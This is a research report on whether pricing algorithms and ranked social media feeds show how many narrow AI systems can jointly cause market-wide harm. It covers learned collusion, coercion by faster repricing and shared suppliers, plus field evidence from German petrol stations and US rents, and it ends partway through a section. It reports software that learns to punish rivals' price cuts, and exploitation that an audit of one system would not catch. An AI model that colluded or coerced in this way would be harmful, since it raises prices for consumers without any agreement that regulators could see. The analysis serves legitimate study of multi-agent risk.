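# Pricing algorithms and social media feeds as precedents for harm from many narrow AI systems

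## The two cases and the argument drawn from them

Many shops, landlords and petrol stations now use pricing algorithms, which set or recommend prices from data on demand, costs and rivals' prices. Social media companies use ranking systems, which order posts or videos for each user and so determine most of what users see. Both are narrow agents, meaning systems that pursue one measurable goal in one setting, such as a shop's profit or the time a user spends in an app. Economists have studied whether pricing algorithms raise prices across whole markets, while political scientists and psychologists have studied whether ranked feeds change what whole populations watch, believe and feel.

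Some writers on AI risk treat pricing algorithms and social media feeds as early examples of a more general danger. They argue that many simple systems, none of which looks dangerous on inspection, can together cause a lasting change in a whole market or population that nobody set up any of them to produce. One name for such a change is aggregate drift. If these writers are right, even careful checks of individual AI systems will miss this kind of harm.

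### Two petrol stations

Two stations face each other across a road. Each runs software that looks up the other's posted price, along with past sales and the weather, and changes its own price many times a day. Suppose the two sell 10,000 litres a day between them, and each has only two prices to choose from, one that leaves a margin of 7 cents a litre and one that leaves 10. (The margin is the retail price, net of taxes, minus the wholesale cost.) When the prices match, the stations split the trade evenly. When they differ, the cheaper station sells 9,000 litres. The numbers are illustrative, and they give each station these daily profits:

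| | Rival's margin 7 cents | Rival's margin 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Own margin 7 cents | €350 | €630 |
| Own margin 10 cents | €100 | €500 |

The lower price earns more that day whatever the rival does. It is therefore the competitive price, the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price for a single round while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call this the one-round Nash price, and any price above it is supracompetitive.

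Both stations would earn more at 10 cents, though, and they compete again the next day. A station that undercuts from 10 cents gains €130 on the first day. If the rival then lowers its price too and keeps it low, the station loses €150 on every day after that. If the rival's software responds within minutes, the first day's gain shrinks to almost nothing. The higher price can therefore hold through what economists call tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive price without any agreement or communication. Drivers on that road pay €300 a day more than they would under competition, or about €1.50 on a 50-litre tank. The arithmetic shows that 10 cents can last once both stations charge it, but not that software would reach that price on its own.

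Pricing software can also go wrong without any collusion. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, an early concept paper by Chiodo and Müller (2025), recounts a 2011 case involving two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's rule set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other seller's rule set its price at 1.270589 times the cheapest, perhaps because that seller didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy if an order came in. Together the two rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 each day, until a biology text cost $23,698,655.93. Chiodo and Müller call this a collision and distinguish it from collusion. Neither seller gained from it, and when one of them noticed, that seller repriced the book and switched the rule off. The two petrol stations are a harder case because both owners profit from the drift, so neither has a reason to switch anything off.

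### A feed that picks the next video

In engagement ranking, software estimates the chance that a user will click on, watch, comment on or share each candidate video, then plays the one with the highest score. For example, after a user finishes a short video about fixing a bicycle chain, the software will play an angry video about cyclists and drivers if it scores slightly higher than a calm one about tyre pressure.

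One such choice hardly matters, but the system makes it again for every video and every user, and creators can see which videos spread. Over months, what people watch and what creators make could both change, although nobody wrote either change into the system's goal. Experiments can test whether they have changed and by how much, but the results are much less clear-cut than this example.

The feed also differs from the road, though the general argument tends to blur this. The road has two systems with two owners, and the drift comes from how each responds to the other. A feed is usually one system with one owner acting on millions of people, and the drift comes from repetition. "Many narrow systems" fits the feed only if one counts each user's feed separately, or counts the several platforms that compete for the same attention. The difference affects remedies, because a limit on one company's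 ranking system reaches everyone who uses that platform, while a limit on one station's software reaches only one of the two stations on a road.

### Limits on one system and rules for everyone

A per-system constraint is a limit on what one system may use, pursue or do that an inspector can check by examining that system alone. A company might bar its pricing software from using a rival's confidential sales data, or a social media company might stop counting comments when it ranks posts in its feed. AI safety researchers have proposed a more general limit of this kind, called an impact penalty. It is a term in a system's objective that lowers the system's score for changing its surroundings relative to a baseline such as doing nothing.

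Market-level regulation binds all participants at once, or judges them by the outcome for the whole market or population. Examples would be a law that limits every petrol station in a country to one price increase a day, or a rule that takes effect whenever average margins pass some threshold.

Per-system constraints and market-level regulation overlap somewhat. The once-a-day rule looks like a per-system constraint because an inspector could check it station by station. But it belongs with market-level regulation because its effect depends on every station being subject to it. A station that adopted the rule alone would mostly give its rival an advantage. Some disagreements about whether "limiting the algorithm" works are really about how many algorithms the limit covers.

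### The argument as five premises

No one writer sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs:

1. Prices and attention shifted in the aggregate, because of the software.
2. Each system was harmless on its own.
3. Limits on single systems did not contain the shift.
4. Market-wide rules did contain it, or could.
5. Future AI agents resemble these systems in the ways that matter.

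The conclusion is that limiting and testing AI agents one by one will not be enough, and that somebody will have to make rules for the whole population of agents.

Each premise can fail separately. Without the first, there is no harm to learn from. The second is the surprising one, because if an inspector with the right test could have seen that a given station's software would push prices up, the lesson would be to use better tests. The third is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that nobody has seriously tried limits on single systems, which would leave open whether such limits could work. The words "or could" make the fourth much easier to grant. A rule that has measurably lowered prices is evidence, but one that might do so is a proposal, and proposals for better limits on single systems deserve the same credit.

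### Who argues for which part

The oldest of the main sources is Critch and Krueger (2020), *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. It is about human extinction, which they think could come from "the aggregate behavior of many AI systems" as well as from a single one. They note that most technical safety research had looked at one person or institution handing a task to one AI system. They think this is too narrow because soon after anyone learns to delegate effectively to a powerful system, others will have strong incentives to copy it or to demand a share in controlling it, an idea they call the multiplicity thesis. The world would then contain many systems and owners, whatever the first developer intended.

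Critch and Krueger also give an example of harm that no single group causes. One group deploys a system that lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm, the first group's system picks it up, and the combination is dangerous though neither group built anything dangerous. They use the term "AI pollution" and compare the situation to carbon emissions, where each country follows local incentives. This is close to the second premise.

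They are more careful about the third and fourth premises than the people who cite them sometimes suggest. They describe an optimistic view that if people can each control their own AI system, they will handle the remaining problems through ordinary coordination, as countries did when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after the discovery that CFCs damage the ozone layer. They contrast this with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted badly. They don't say which view is right, and conclude that it is wise to prepare. The Montreal Protocol is itself a rule for everyone at once, so even their optimistic case relies on the fourth premise.

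Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) discuss both pricing algorithms and social media in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. On systemic and delayed harms, they write that single actions may look unimportant while "in aggregate, the outcomes can be destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix". Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that, on the evidence they cite, might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They are more cautious about social media, describing its part in polarisation, mental health problems and false news as speculation and adding that many of these claims have evidence on both sides, so the argument's first premise needs stronger support than they provide.

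Chan and colleagues use "collective disempowerment", the phrase most often taken from this paper, for a different problem, the loss of a community's ability to decide together how to govern itself. In one version, separate groups each hand more decisions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, and the danger may be too small for any one group to worry about. In another, power becomes concentrated among the few people who build and run the systems. The first version resembles the petrol station case, but concerns authority instead of prices. Kulveit and colleagues later developed a broader argument along these lines, which they call "gradual disempowerment". Neither the rent algorithm nor the feeds serve as evidence for collective disempowerment, and Chan and colleagues stress that ceding power in this way is not inevitable.

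What they do supply for the fifth premise is a way to make "resemble" more exact. They list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent:

- underspecification, or how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, or how far it acts without a person in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if built for one quantifiable objective
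- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time

Software that changes a station's prices by itself scores high on directness and goal-directedness, while software that only recommends a price to a manager scores lower on directness. Older pricing rules and feeds do less long-term planning than the agents people worry about, and this is their largest shortfall. However, Chan and colleagues point out that platforms such as YouTube had already deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward over time.

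The fullest version of the argument comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Their case study of market collusion is German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and they note that such systems can learn to collude without any developer intending it. They state the second premise directly, writing that a system evaluated in isolation "may function as intended locally while contributing to significant harms globally". Under "Alignment is Not Enough", they argue that even capable agents, each faithful to its own user, may together produce disastrous outcomes. For the fourth premise, they suggest enforced pauses, returns to an earlier strategy when behaviour passes a threshold, staggered updates and caps on the number of interacting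 agents. They cite the halt in trading during the 2010 crash as a precedent.

Hammond and colleagues have data on petrol stations, but their example for feeds is hypothetical. They imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network that slowly shifts users' politics, although each bot only raises engagement or filters unwanted content. They say that discussion of such emergent goals is speculative, and they call the current understanding of how harm might arise from many narrow systems "rudimentary at best".

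These three sources are also less independent than they look. Krueger is an author of the first two, and Alan Chan of the second and third. Their agreement comes from within one fairly small research community, so the evidence has to come from the economists and social scientists who measured prices and feeds.

### What "contained" has to mean

The third and fourth premises both depend on what "contain" means. Containing a harm should mean that its aggregate effect measurably falls, relative to a comparison that shows what would have happened otherwise. If a company complies with a rule by no longer using its rivals' data, but margins on the road stay at 10 cents, the rule has not contained the harm.

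Judging whether a rule worked requires comparing prices with and without it. In the example of the two stations, the software raises the margin from 7 cents to 10, a regulator introduces a rule, and a year later the margin is 8 cents. If the margin fell from 10 cents to 9 over the same year on similar roads where the same software runs without the rule, then the rule undid only one cent of the three-cent rise. If the margin on those roads also fell to 8 cents, the rule had no detectable effect. Likewise, no one can say that a limit on single systems failed unless someone has put it in place and measured prices with and without it.

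The comparison is harder to make for feeds. A researcher can give some users a chronological feed and compare them with users who keep the ranked one. This measures how ranking affects a person when everyone else's feed stays the same. But people still make videos for the ranked feed, and users with the chronological feed still see those videos. A change in what the whole population watches and posts could therefore affect both groups equally and leave no difference between them.

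## How separate pricing algorithms reach prices above the competitive level

Economists have described five ways in which software like that of the two petrol stations could reach the higher price without being told to. Their requirements differ widely. One requires the software to practise for hundreds of thousands of rounds, while another requires only that one seller change prices faster than its rival. An objection that rules out one can therefore fail to rule out the others.

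### Learning to answer a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs had no instructions to collude, no way of communicating and no information about demand. Customers in this market choose between the two products and buying nothing, according to the logit formula, a standard model of consumer choice:

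D₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

D₁ is the fraction of customers who buy from seller 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Each product has quality a, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products look to customers, and when μ is close to zero nearly everyone buys the cheaper one. In the baseline, a is 2, a₀ is 0, μ is 0.25 and each unit costs the seller 1, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × D₁ per round.

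With these numbers, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, each seller serves 47% of customers and earns about 0.223 a round. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.338 a round on each.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.93 and one of them drops to 1.60. The price-cutter's share rises from 36% to 68%, and it earns about 0.407 in that round. Whether the cut is profitable depends on how the rival responds. The totals below are the price-cutter's profits over all future rounds, with each round counting 0.95 times as much as the one before.

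| What happens | First round | Later rounds | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 6.75 |
| One cuts to 1.60 and the rival never reacts | 0.407 | 0.407 | 8.14 |
| One cuts to 1.60, then both charge 1.47 for good | 0.407 | 0.223 | 4.64 |
| One cuts to 1.60, then both charge 1.47 for one round and go back to 1.93 | 0.407 | 0.223 once, then 0.338 | 6.71 |

Even a single round at the competitive price after a price cut makes the cut a small loss. The experiment tested whether software would learn by itself to respond to a price cut.

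Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which each program keeps a table. The rows are the situations the program can face, which here means the two prices from the last round. The columns are the 15 prices it can charge. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells, and each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program changes one cell:

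new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × highest value in the next situation's row)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. Suppose α is 0.15, the cell holds 6.00, the program earned 0.338 in the round, and the best entry in the next row is 6.50. The new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.338 + 0.95 × 6.50), or about 6.08. The program picks prices at random very often at first, then less and less. Otherwise it charges the price with the highest value in its current row.

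To measure the result, they compared profits with the two benchmarks:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the sellers earn as much as a single owner would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination examined most closely, it averaged 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 a round.

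To test whether high prices only meant that the programs had failed to find a profitable cut, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When a pair had settled at 1.78, a common outcome, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases and reduced discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

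Programs without memory, which could not punish a rival's earlier price cut, ended up close to the competitive price. Profits also fell when future losses mattered much less, which weakens the threat of punishment. When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 points of that 16% could come from rounding to the nearest of the 15 prices. These results are good evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for this pattern of reward and punishment.

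### Practice time and what the software can see

The most obvious problem is that the programs take a long time to settle. At the middle of the range of settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average, which would take about eight years if each program changed its price every five minutes.

Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to climb long before the programs settle, and that a seller could first train its software in a simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds. But when they split up trained pairs and matched the programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. By contrast, Eschenbaum and colleagues, cited in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026), found that Q-learning programs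 did not price collusively when they had trained outside the market where they would operate.

Adding sellers also weakens the effect, though less than one might expect. The profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random, and price cuts were then often profitable.

Firms may have little reason to use Q-learning. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, describe it as complex, slow and costly to train, and they cite work by den Boer and colleagues in which simpler pricing methods outperform it. They add that the definition of the program's state, the discount factor and the exploration rate all need careful calibration for collusion to last. That is fair for the state and the discount factor, but less so for the exploration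 rate, since the profit gain stayed above 70% across the range that Calvano and colleagues tried.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes pointed out that Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it charged, although a seller who knows anything about demand could also estimate what other prices would have earned. *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, an article from the US research institute Brookings, describes work in which giving the software one simple fact, that lower prices bring a larger share of sales, removed the collusive outcome.

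In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the programs Asker and colleagues studied explore mechanically. They argue that programs that update one cell at a time do learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. Their reply doesn't show that better-informed software would collude too.

The timing of price changes also matters. In the original experiment, both programs change price at the same time, which real sellers rarely do. Conjeaud and colleagues kept the same simulated market but had each seller change price at its own random times, and varied how often the two changed price together.

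When each program could see its rival's current price, the profit gain stayed high and the punishment pattern persisted, even if the programs never set prices at the same moment. When each could see only the rival's average price since it last changed its own, punishment almost disappeared if the programs rarely set prices at the same moment, and profits were barely above those of programs that priced at random. Each setting had only ten sessions, compared with 1,000 in the original experiment, but the gap between the two cases was large.

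The objection about timing therefore doesn't rule out learned punishment where rivals can read each other's current prices, as petrol stations can. The time programs need to learn it is the harder objection, because Conjeaud and colleagues also gave each program a million updates.

### Changing prices faster than the rival

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe how algorithms can raise prices without learning when some sellers can change prices faster than others. They collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers between 2018 and 2019. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day and two once a week. The fast retailers also changed their prices more often after a slow one had changed its prices.

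The slow seller has to set a price for the whole week, knowing that the fast seller's software will respond almost at once. If it cuts its price, the fast seller cuts too, so the slow seller gains few customers. If it raises its price, the fast seller also goes up a little, so the slow seller loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. Both responses push the slow seller towards a higher price. The fast seller's best reply to a higher price is usually to raise its own, so both end up above the competitive level.

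*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) includes an example simple enough to work by hand. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − 0.75 × (own price) + 0.5 × (rival's price). If they set prices at the same time, both charge 1.00. If one seller can respond instantly to the other's price, the outcome depends on the rule in its software. The undercutting row in the table uses the same demand formula, but Brown and MacKay don't work out that rule for this example.

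| Fast seller's rule | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both set prices at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always make the most profitable reply | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Always charge 0.10 less | 1.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Always match | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, otherwise make the most profitable reply | 2.15 | 1.93 | 0.76 | 1.21 |

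The fast seller's promise to undercut nearly doubles both prices. The slow seller knows that it will be 0.10 more expensive whatever price it sets, so a cut wins it hardly any customers from its rival. In a similar example from Brookings, a rule to undercut by $3 raises prices from a competitive $15 to about $20 at the slow seller and $17 at the fast one. A shopper who looked only at the fast seller might take its low prices and quick reactions as signs of healthy competition.

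The last rule is the only one in the table that contains a threat. It is worse for customers than a cartel, which would charge 2.00 for each product, as a single owner of both would. Brown and MacKay call this coercion. It works even on a rival that cares only about this period's profit and so can't take part in ordinary collusion.

Speed alone does not produce the prices in the more extreme rows. When the slow seller charges 1.90, the fast seller would earn more at 1.30 than at the 1.80 its rule sets, so it has to be committed to the rule. Brown and MacKay argue that software provides this commitment, because firms rewrite their pricing rules much less often than the rules change prices. Without commitment beyond the current period, the outcome is the second row, where prices rise by 5% and 14%. Their model of the allergy-drug retailers is closer to that case. It predicts average prices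 5% higher than if all five retailers set prices simultaneously, profits 10% higher and consumer surplus (the value customers get beyond what they pay) 4% lower. These estimates come from a model fitted to market data, and nobody observed the same retailers without their software.

The objections to Q-learning mostly don't apply to this mechanism. The fast seller's rule can be a single line of code, and the mechanism works because of uneven timing, which weakens some forms of learned collusion. Without a difference in speed or a commitment to a rule, prices in the model return to the competitive level. But sellers who can choose their own speed have a reason not to match each other, because in the model each earns more by being either faster or slower than its rival.

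Competition law does little to address these higher prices because the sellers have not agreed to anything. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) develops this point and treats the higher prices as a form of consumer harm distinct from both explicit and tacit collusion.

### Profiting from the way a rival learns

Prices can rise above the competitive level even if the slow seller doesn't know that its rival uses a pricing rule. In an extension of their 2025 model, Brown and MacKay have the slow seller try small price changes and watch only its own profits. Each time it lowers its price, the fast seller quickly does the same, which makes the cut less profitable, so the slow seller gradually raises its price. If the two set prices at the same time, the same learning method leads to the competitive price.

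Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study no-regret learning algorithms in a setting without fast reactions. Regret is how much more a system could have earned, in hindsight, by following a better fixed rule, such as always charging one particular price. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which sounds like a minimum standard for sensible pricing. According to Baek and colleagues' summary of the result, prices end up above the competitive level if one seller commits to any no-regret algorithm and the other then chooses its prices to do roughly as well as it can against that algorithm.

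An example invented for this report shows how prices can rise above the competitive level without threats. Two sellers offer the same item, which costs them nothing to supply, and one customer a day buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 100 cents. If both price competitively, they undercut each other down to about a cent. Now suppose that seller B flips a coin every morning and charges 100 cents for heads and 48 for tails, whatever seller A does. After trying various prices, A's software settles on 99 cents, which wins the sale on half the days and earns an average of 49.5 cents a day. A price of 47 cents would win every day but earn only 47. The software has no regret, meaning that no other fixed price would have earned more.

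B sells at 48 cents on the other half of the days and averages 24 cents, far more than it would earn under competition. The customer pays 73.5 cents on average. B never reacts to A, so nothing it does could count as punishment. But on the days when the coin shows tails, B has to price well below A. It could charge 98 cents and still undercut A, but A's software would then find that 97 cents wins every sale, and B would earn nothing.

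This mechanism works without either seller seeing the other's current price, and the learner only has to find one good price, which is far easier than filling in a table of responses to every pair of past prices. However, Baek and colleagues also cite Bichler and colleagues, who proved that a class of common learning algorithms converges to the competitive price when all the sellers use algorithms of that class. Exploitation therefore depends on one seller running a learner while the other takes advantage of it. A would also have to keep accepting a result that is the best available according to its own records, so an audit that measured only A's regret would find nothing wrong.

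### Mistakes in estimating demand

Many firms use a simpler method. They fit a line to their own past prices and sales, charge the most profitable price according to that line, and repeat. The line leaves out rivals' prices, often because the firm can't see them reliably or because the simpler model is easier to run.

The omission matters when prices move together. In the table's demand formula, a seller loses 0.75 sales for each unit it adds to its own price and gains 0.5 for each unit the rival adds. If the rival's price is unrelated to the seller's, the fitted line correctly shows a loss of 0.75, and the two sellers end up at the competitive price of 1.00. If the two prices always rise and fall by the same amount, the line shows a loss of only 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so customers appear much less sensitive to price than they are. The seller's best price on that line is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 2.00,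 which is also what a single owner of both sellers would charge. If the rival's price tends to rise by half as much as the seller's, the two settle at about 1.33.

Earlier researchers had shown that high prices could persist under this kind of pricing, and some had obtained high prices by assuming that the sellers' experiments were correlated from the start. Baek and colleagues asked whether the correlation could arise by itself. In their model, each firm first sets random prices independently of its rivals, then switches to fitting and optimising. If all the firms begin somewhat below the competitive price, each finds that it should charge more, so they all raise prices over the same period. This makes their prices correlated, which flattens the fitted lines and pushes prices up further.

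Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the competitive level when the firms' starting prices are similar and either all above or all below that level. With two firms, more than a quarter of all possible starting points meet this condition. In the simplest case, the firms have the same average starting price and experiment very little around it. If they start below the competitive price, they end at the monopoly price, and if they start between the competitive and monopoly prices, they stay roughly where they began. Simulations with demand estimates from the Boston rental market also produced high prices, sometimes quickly.

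*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares "oblivious" sellers, who ignore rivals' prices when learning demand, with "informed" sellers, who include them. When all sellers are oblivious and shrink their price experiments over time at the usual rate, where prices end up depends on chance. In three runs with identical settings, prices ended near the competitive level, near the collusive level and somewhere between. But a seller that experiments more than the others learns demand better and earns more, which pushes all sellers towards constant experimentation. Because they experiment independently, their prices stop being correlated and the market returns to the competitive price. Informed sellers reach that price without the cost of so many experiments, and they earn more than oblivious sellers in the same market. In this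 model, a self-interested seller should therefore stop ignoring its rivals' prices.

The two papers disagree mainly about what sellers do after the first few months. Baek and colleagues assume that firms experiment once and then stop, while Wu and Zeevi assume that they keep adjusting their prices and, in effect, their methods. The first model is closer to firms that buy software and leave it alone, and the second is closer to firms with a pricing team and access to rivals' prices. So the error can raise prices for a while in markets where sellers are inattentive, but each seller has a reason to fix it.

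Software that does not estimate a demand line can make a related mistake. Conjeaud and colleagues simulated Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish a rival for undercutting. When these programs choose between a high and a low price, they can drift into a cycle. Both charge the low price for a while, and their estimates of its value fall together. Eventually both switch to the high price at once, find it profitable, and keep it until one happens to try undercutting. The cycle depends on both switching together. When the programs changed prices at unrelated times, the first to switch faced a rival still charging the low price and went back down. Prices were then close to the competitive level, so high prices from memoryless learning are unlikely in ordinary shops. They could still matter in repeated auctions, where everyone bids at the same moment.

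### One supplier for several sellers

A shared supplier, one firm whose software sets or recommends prices for several competitors, can raise prices above the competitive level more directly than the rivals' separate programs described so far. If one supplier prices for both sellers in the linear demand example to maximize their combined profit, it will recommend 2.00 to each. It needs no practice rounds because it can count the customers one client wins from the other as a loss to the other client.

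The supplier can push prices above the competitive level even if it tries to find the best price for each client separately. Suppose it sends both clients the same recommendation each day. Their prices then move together, so each client's sales history makes demand look insensitive to price. This is the estimation error from the previous example, but here it doesn't depend on similar starting points. Wu and Zeevi cite Cao and Hu, who found that a shared AI model can produce prices above the competitive level through this kind of correlation.

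An online marketplace can also raise prices without setting or coordinating them. Brown and MacKay point out that marketplaces decide how often sellers may change prices and which pricing tools they can use. A marketplace that favours its sellers' profits over its customers' savings has a reason to give some sellers faster software than others, because that would weaken competition between them.

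The objections about training time and uneven clocks don't apply to a supplier that maximises its clients' combined profit. In practice, though, the supplier has to serve enough of the market, and its clients have to follow its recommendations. A client gains in the short run if it quietly charges less than the recommended 2.00 while the other follows the recommendation, just as the petrol station gains by undercutting from 10 cents.

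A shared supplier is a rather poor precedent for harm from many narrow systems because, as with a ranked feed, one system acts on many people. An inspector could in principle see the problem by examining that system and its list of clients. The other four mechanisms are harder to detect, since each program may look ordinary unless the inspector also knows what the rival is running.

### Telling the mechanisms apart in price data

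Researchers who study real markets rarely see the sellers' code, so they have to infer the mechanism from prices. The models suggest what pattern each mechanism would produce. If sellers have learned to punish price cuts, prices should rise only after both have adopted learning software and had time to train it, and a cut by one should set off a short price war followed by a recovery. If the cause is that one seller reprices faster, prices can rise when only one seller adopts the software, and the faster seller should usually charge less. A seller that exploits a rival's learning algorithm might charge widely varying prices, some of them very low, while the rival's price hardly moves. If the cause is estimation errors, prices should rise together but not respond when one seller cuts its price. A shared supplier should affect its clients' prices more than their competitors' prices.

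Two sellers that both commit to simple pricing rules can raise prices together without learned punishment. Like learned punishment, this requires both sellers to have the software. Brown and MacKay make this point about German petrol stations, where prices in two-station markets rose only once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. They interpret that pattern as a sign of either collusion or rules that both stations had committed to, and it is not possible to tell which from the prices alone.

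## What happened to prices where the algorithms were adopted

The best-known field evidence that pricing algorithms raise margins is a study of German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). The economists had unusually detailed price data, because a government unit publishes the stations' prices as they change, but they did not know which stations had bought pricing software.

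### Working out which petrol stations had the software

Firms seldom reveal what pricing technology they use, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. They therefore looked for stations whose behaviour changed suddenly. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's four authors, list the four markers they used:

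- how often a station changed its price each day
- how quickly it responded to a rival's price change
- how strongly its price responded to crude oil shocks
- how strongly its price responded to local weather

For each station and marker, the economists searched for the week that best divided the data into a "before" and an "after". They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. For example, if a station went from five price changes a day to twelve in June 2017, a new manager could be the reason. If it also began responding to rivals' price changes within minutes that same month, software would be the likelier explanation. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when software companies were promoting pricing software. None of the markers measures the level of prices or margins, so the method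 doesn't simply pick out stations whose margins rose.

Stations also choose whether to adopt. A station on a road that is getting busier might buy the software and earn higher margins because of the traffic, and the increase could be wrongly attributed to the software. To deal with this, the economists used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but affects a station's margin only through adoption. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, as a sign that headquarters was supporting the software. A brand's national decision should have little to do with traffic on one road.

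The instrument would give misleading results if a brand changed something else at the same time, such as its national pricing policy. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations with no rival nearby, and the economists found no increase there.

### Margins at German petrol stations

According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only stations with local competitors saw an increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted, and the increase was almost 40% compared with similar markets where none had. The published abstract describes the same pattern without percentages. The notice for a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives the last figure as 30%, so a range of 30–40% is safer than either number.

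In the example of the two stations, a 15% increase in the 7-cent margin is about 1 cent a litre. A 40% increase is 2.8 cents, or €1.40 on a 50-litre tank. The pump price rises by a much smaller percentage because the margin is only a small part of it.

The results fit a loss of competition better than improved demand forecasting, which should also have raised profits at stations without rivals and at stations that adopted alone. They also fit poorly with uneven repricing speed, which can raise prices when only one seller adopts. Clark and Ershov add that once all stations in a market had adopted, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This pattern could come from algorithms that learned to punish price cuts or from a simple price-matching rule.

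Nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. Clark and Ershov say that this matters for regulators and recommend a census of the products in use. It matters equally for the claim that many narrow systems add up to harm. If two neighbours used different products, two separate systems softened competition between them, but if they used the same product, the case is closer to one of a shared supplier.

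The total effect on Germany was also fairly small, because the large increases were local. If a fifth of stations adopted the algorithms and raised their margins by 15%, and the others changed nothing, the average margin across the country rose by about 3%.

### American rents

Researchers know more about the software that sets apartment rents in the United States, because landlords and software companies often announced their deals. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected these announcements, conference surveys and social media posts by hand, and matched them to yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments in their data used pricing software, as did all 20 of the largest management companies.

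Nearly all of these landlords used either YieldStar, owned by the software company RealPage, or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from Rainmaker in December 2017. Both recommend rents and leave the decision to the manager. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accept the recommendation 80–90% of the time.

Rents could change because the software detects shifts in demand sooner than a manager would, or because it recommends the rents that earn the most for all its clients together. Calder-Wang and Kim call the second possibility coordination, using the word only for the resulting rents. They didn't look for an agreement and take no position on whether anyone broke the law.

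In a recession, quick reactions to the market should lower rents, while coordination should keep them up, which helps to tell the two apart. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and had fewer empty apartments. From about 2014 they charged more and had more empty apartments. The software helped landlords to follow the market, and for a few years some tenants paid less because of it.

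One test for coordination compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where more buildings used the same pricing software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Neither faster price adjustment alone nor strong local demand would explain this, because each would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Higher costs could explain it if they happened to be concentrated in the neighbourhoods where the software was common.

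### Testing whether landlords priced as a group

Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. When a typical building raised its rent by 1%, it lost about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data had raised rents by 1% together, they would have lost only 1.3%, which is why coordination is profitable.

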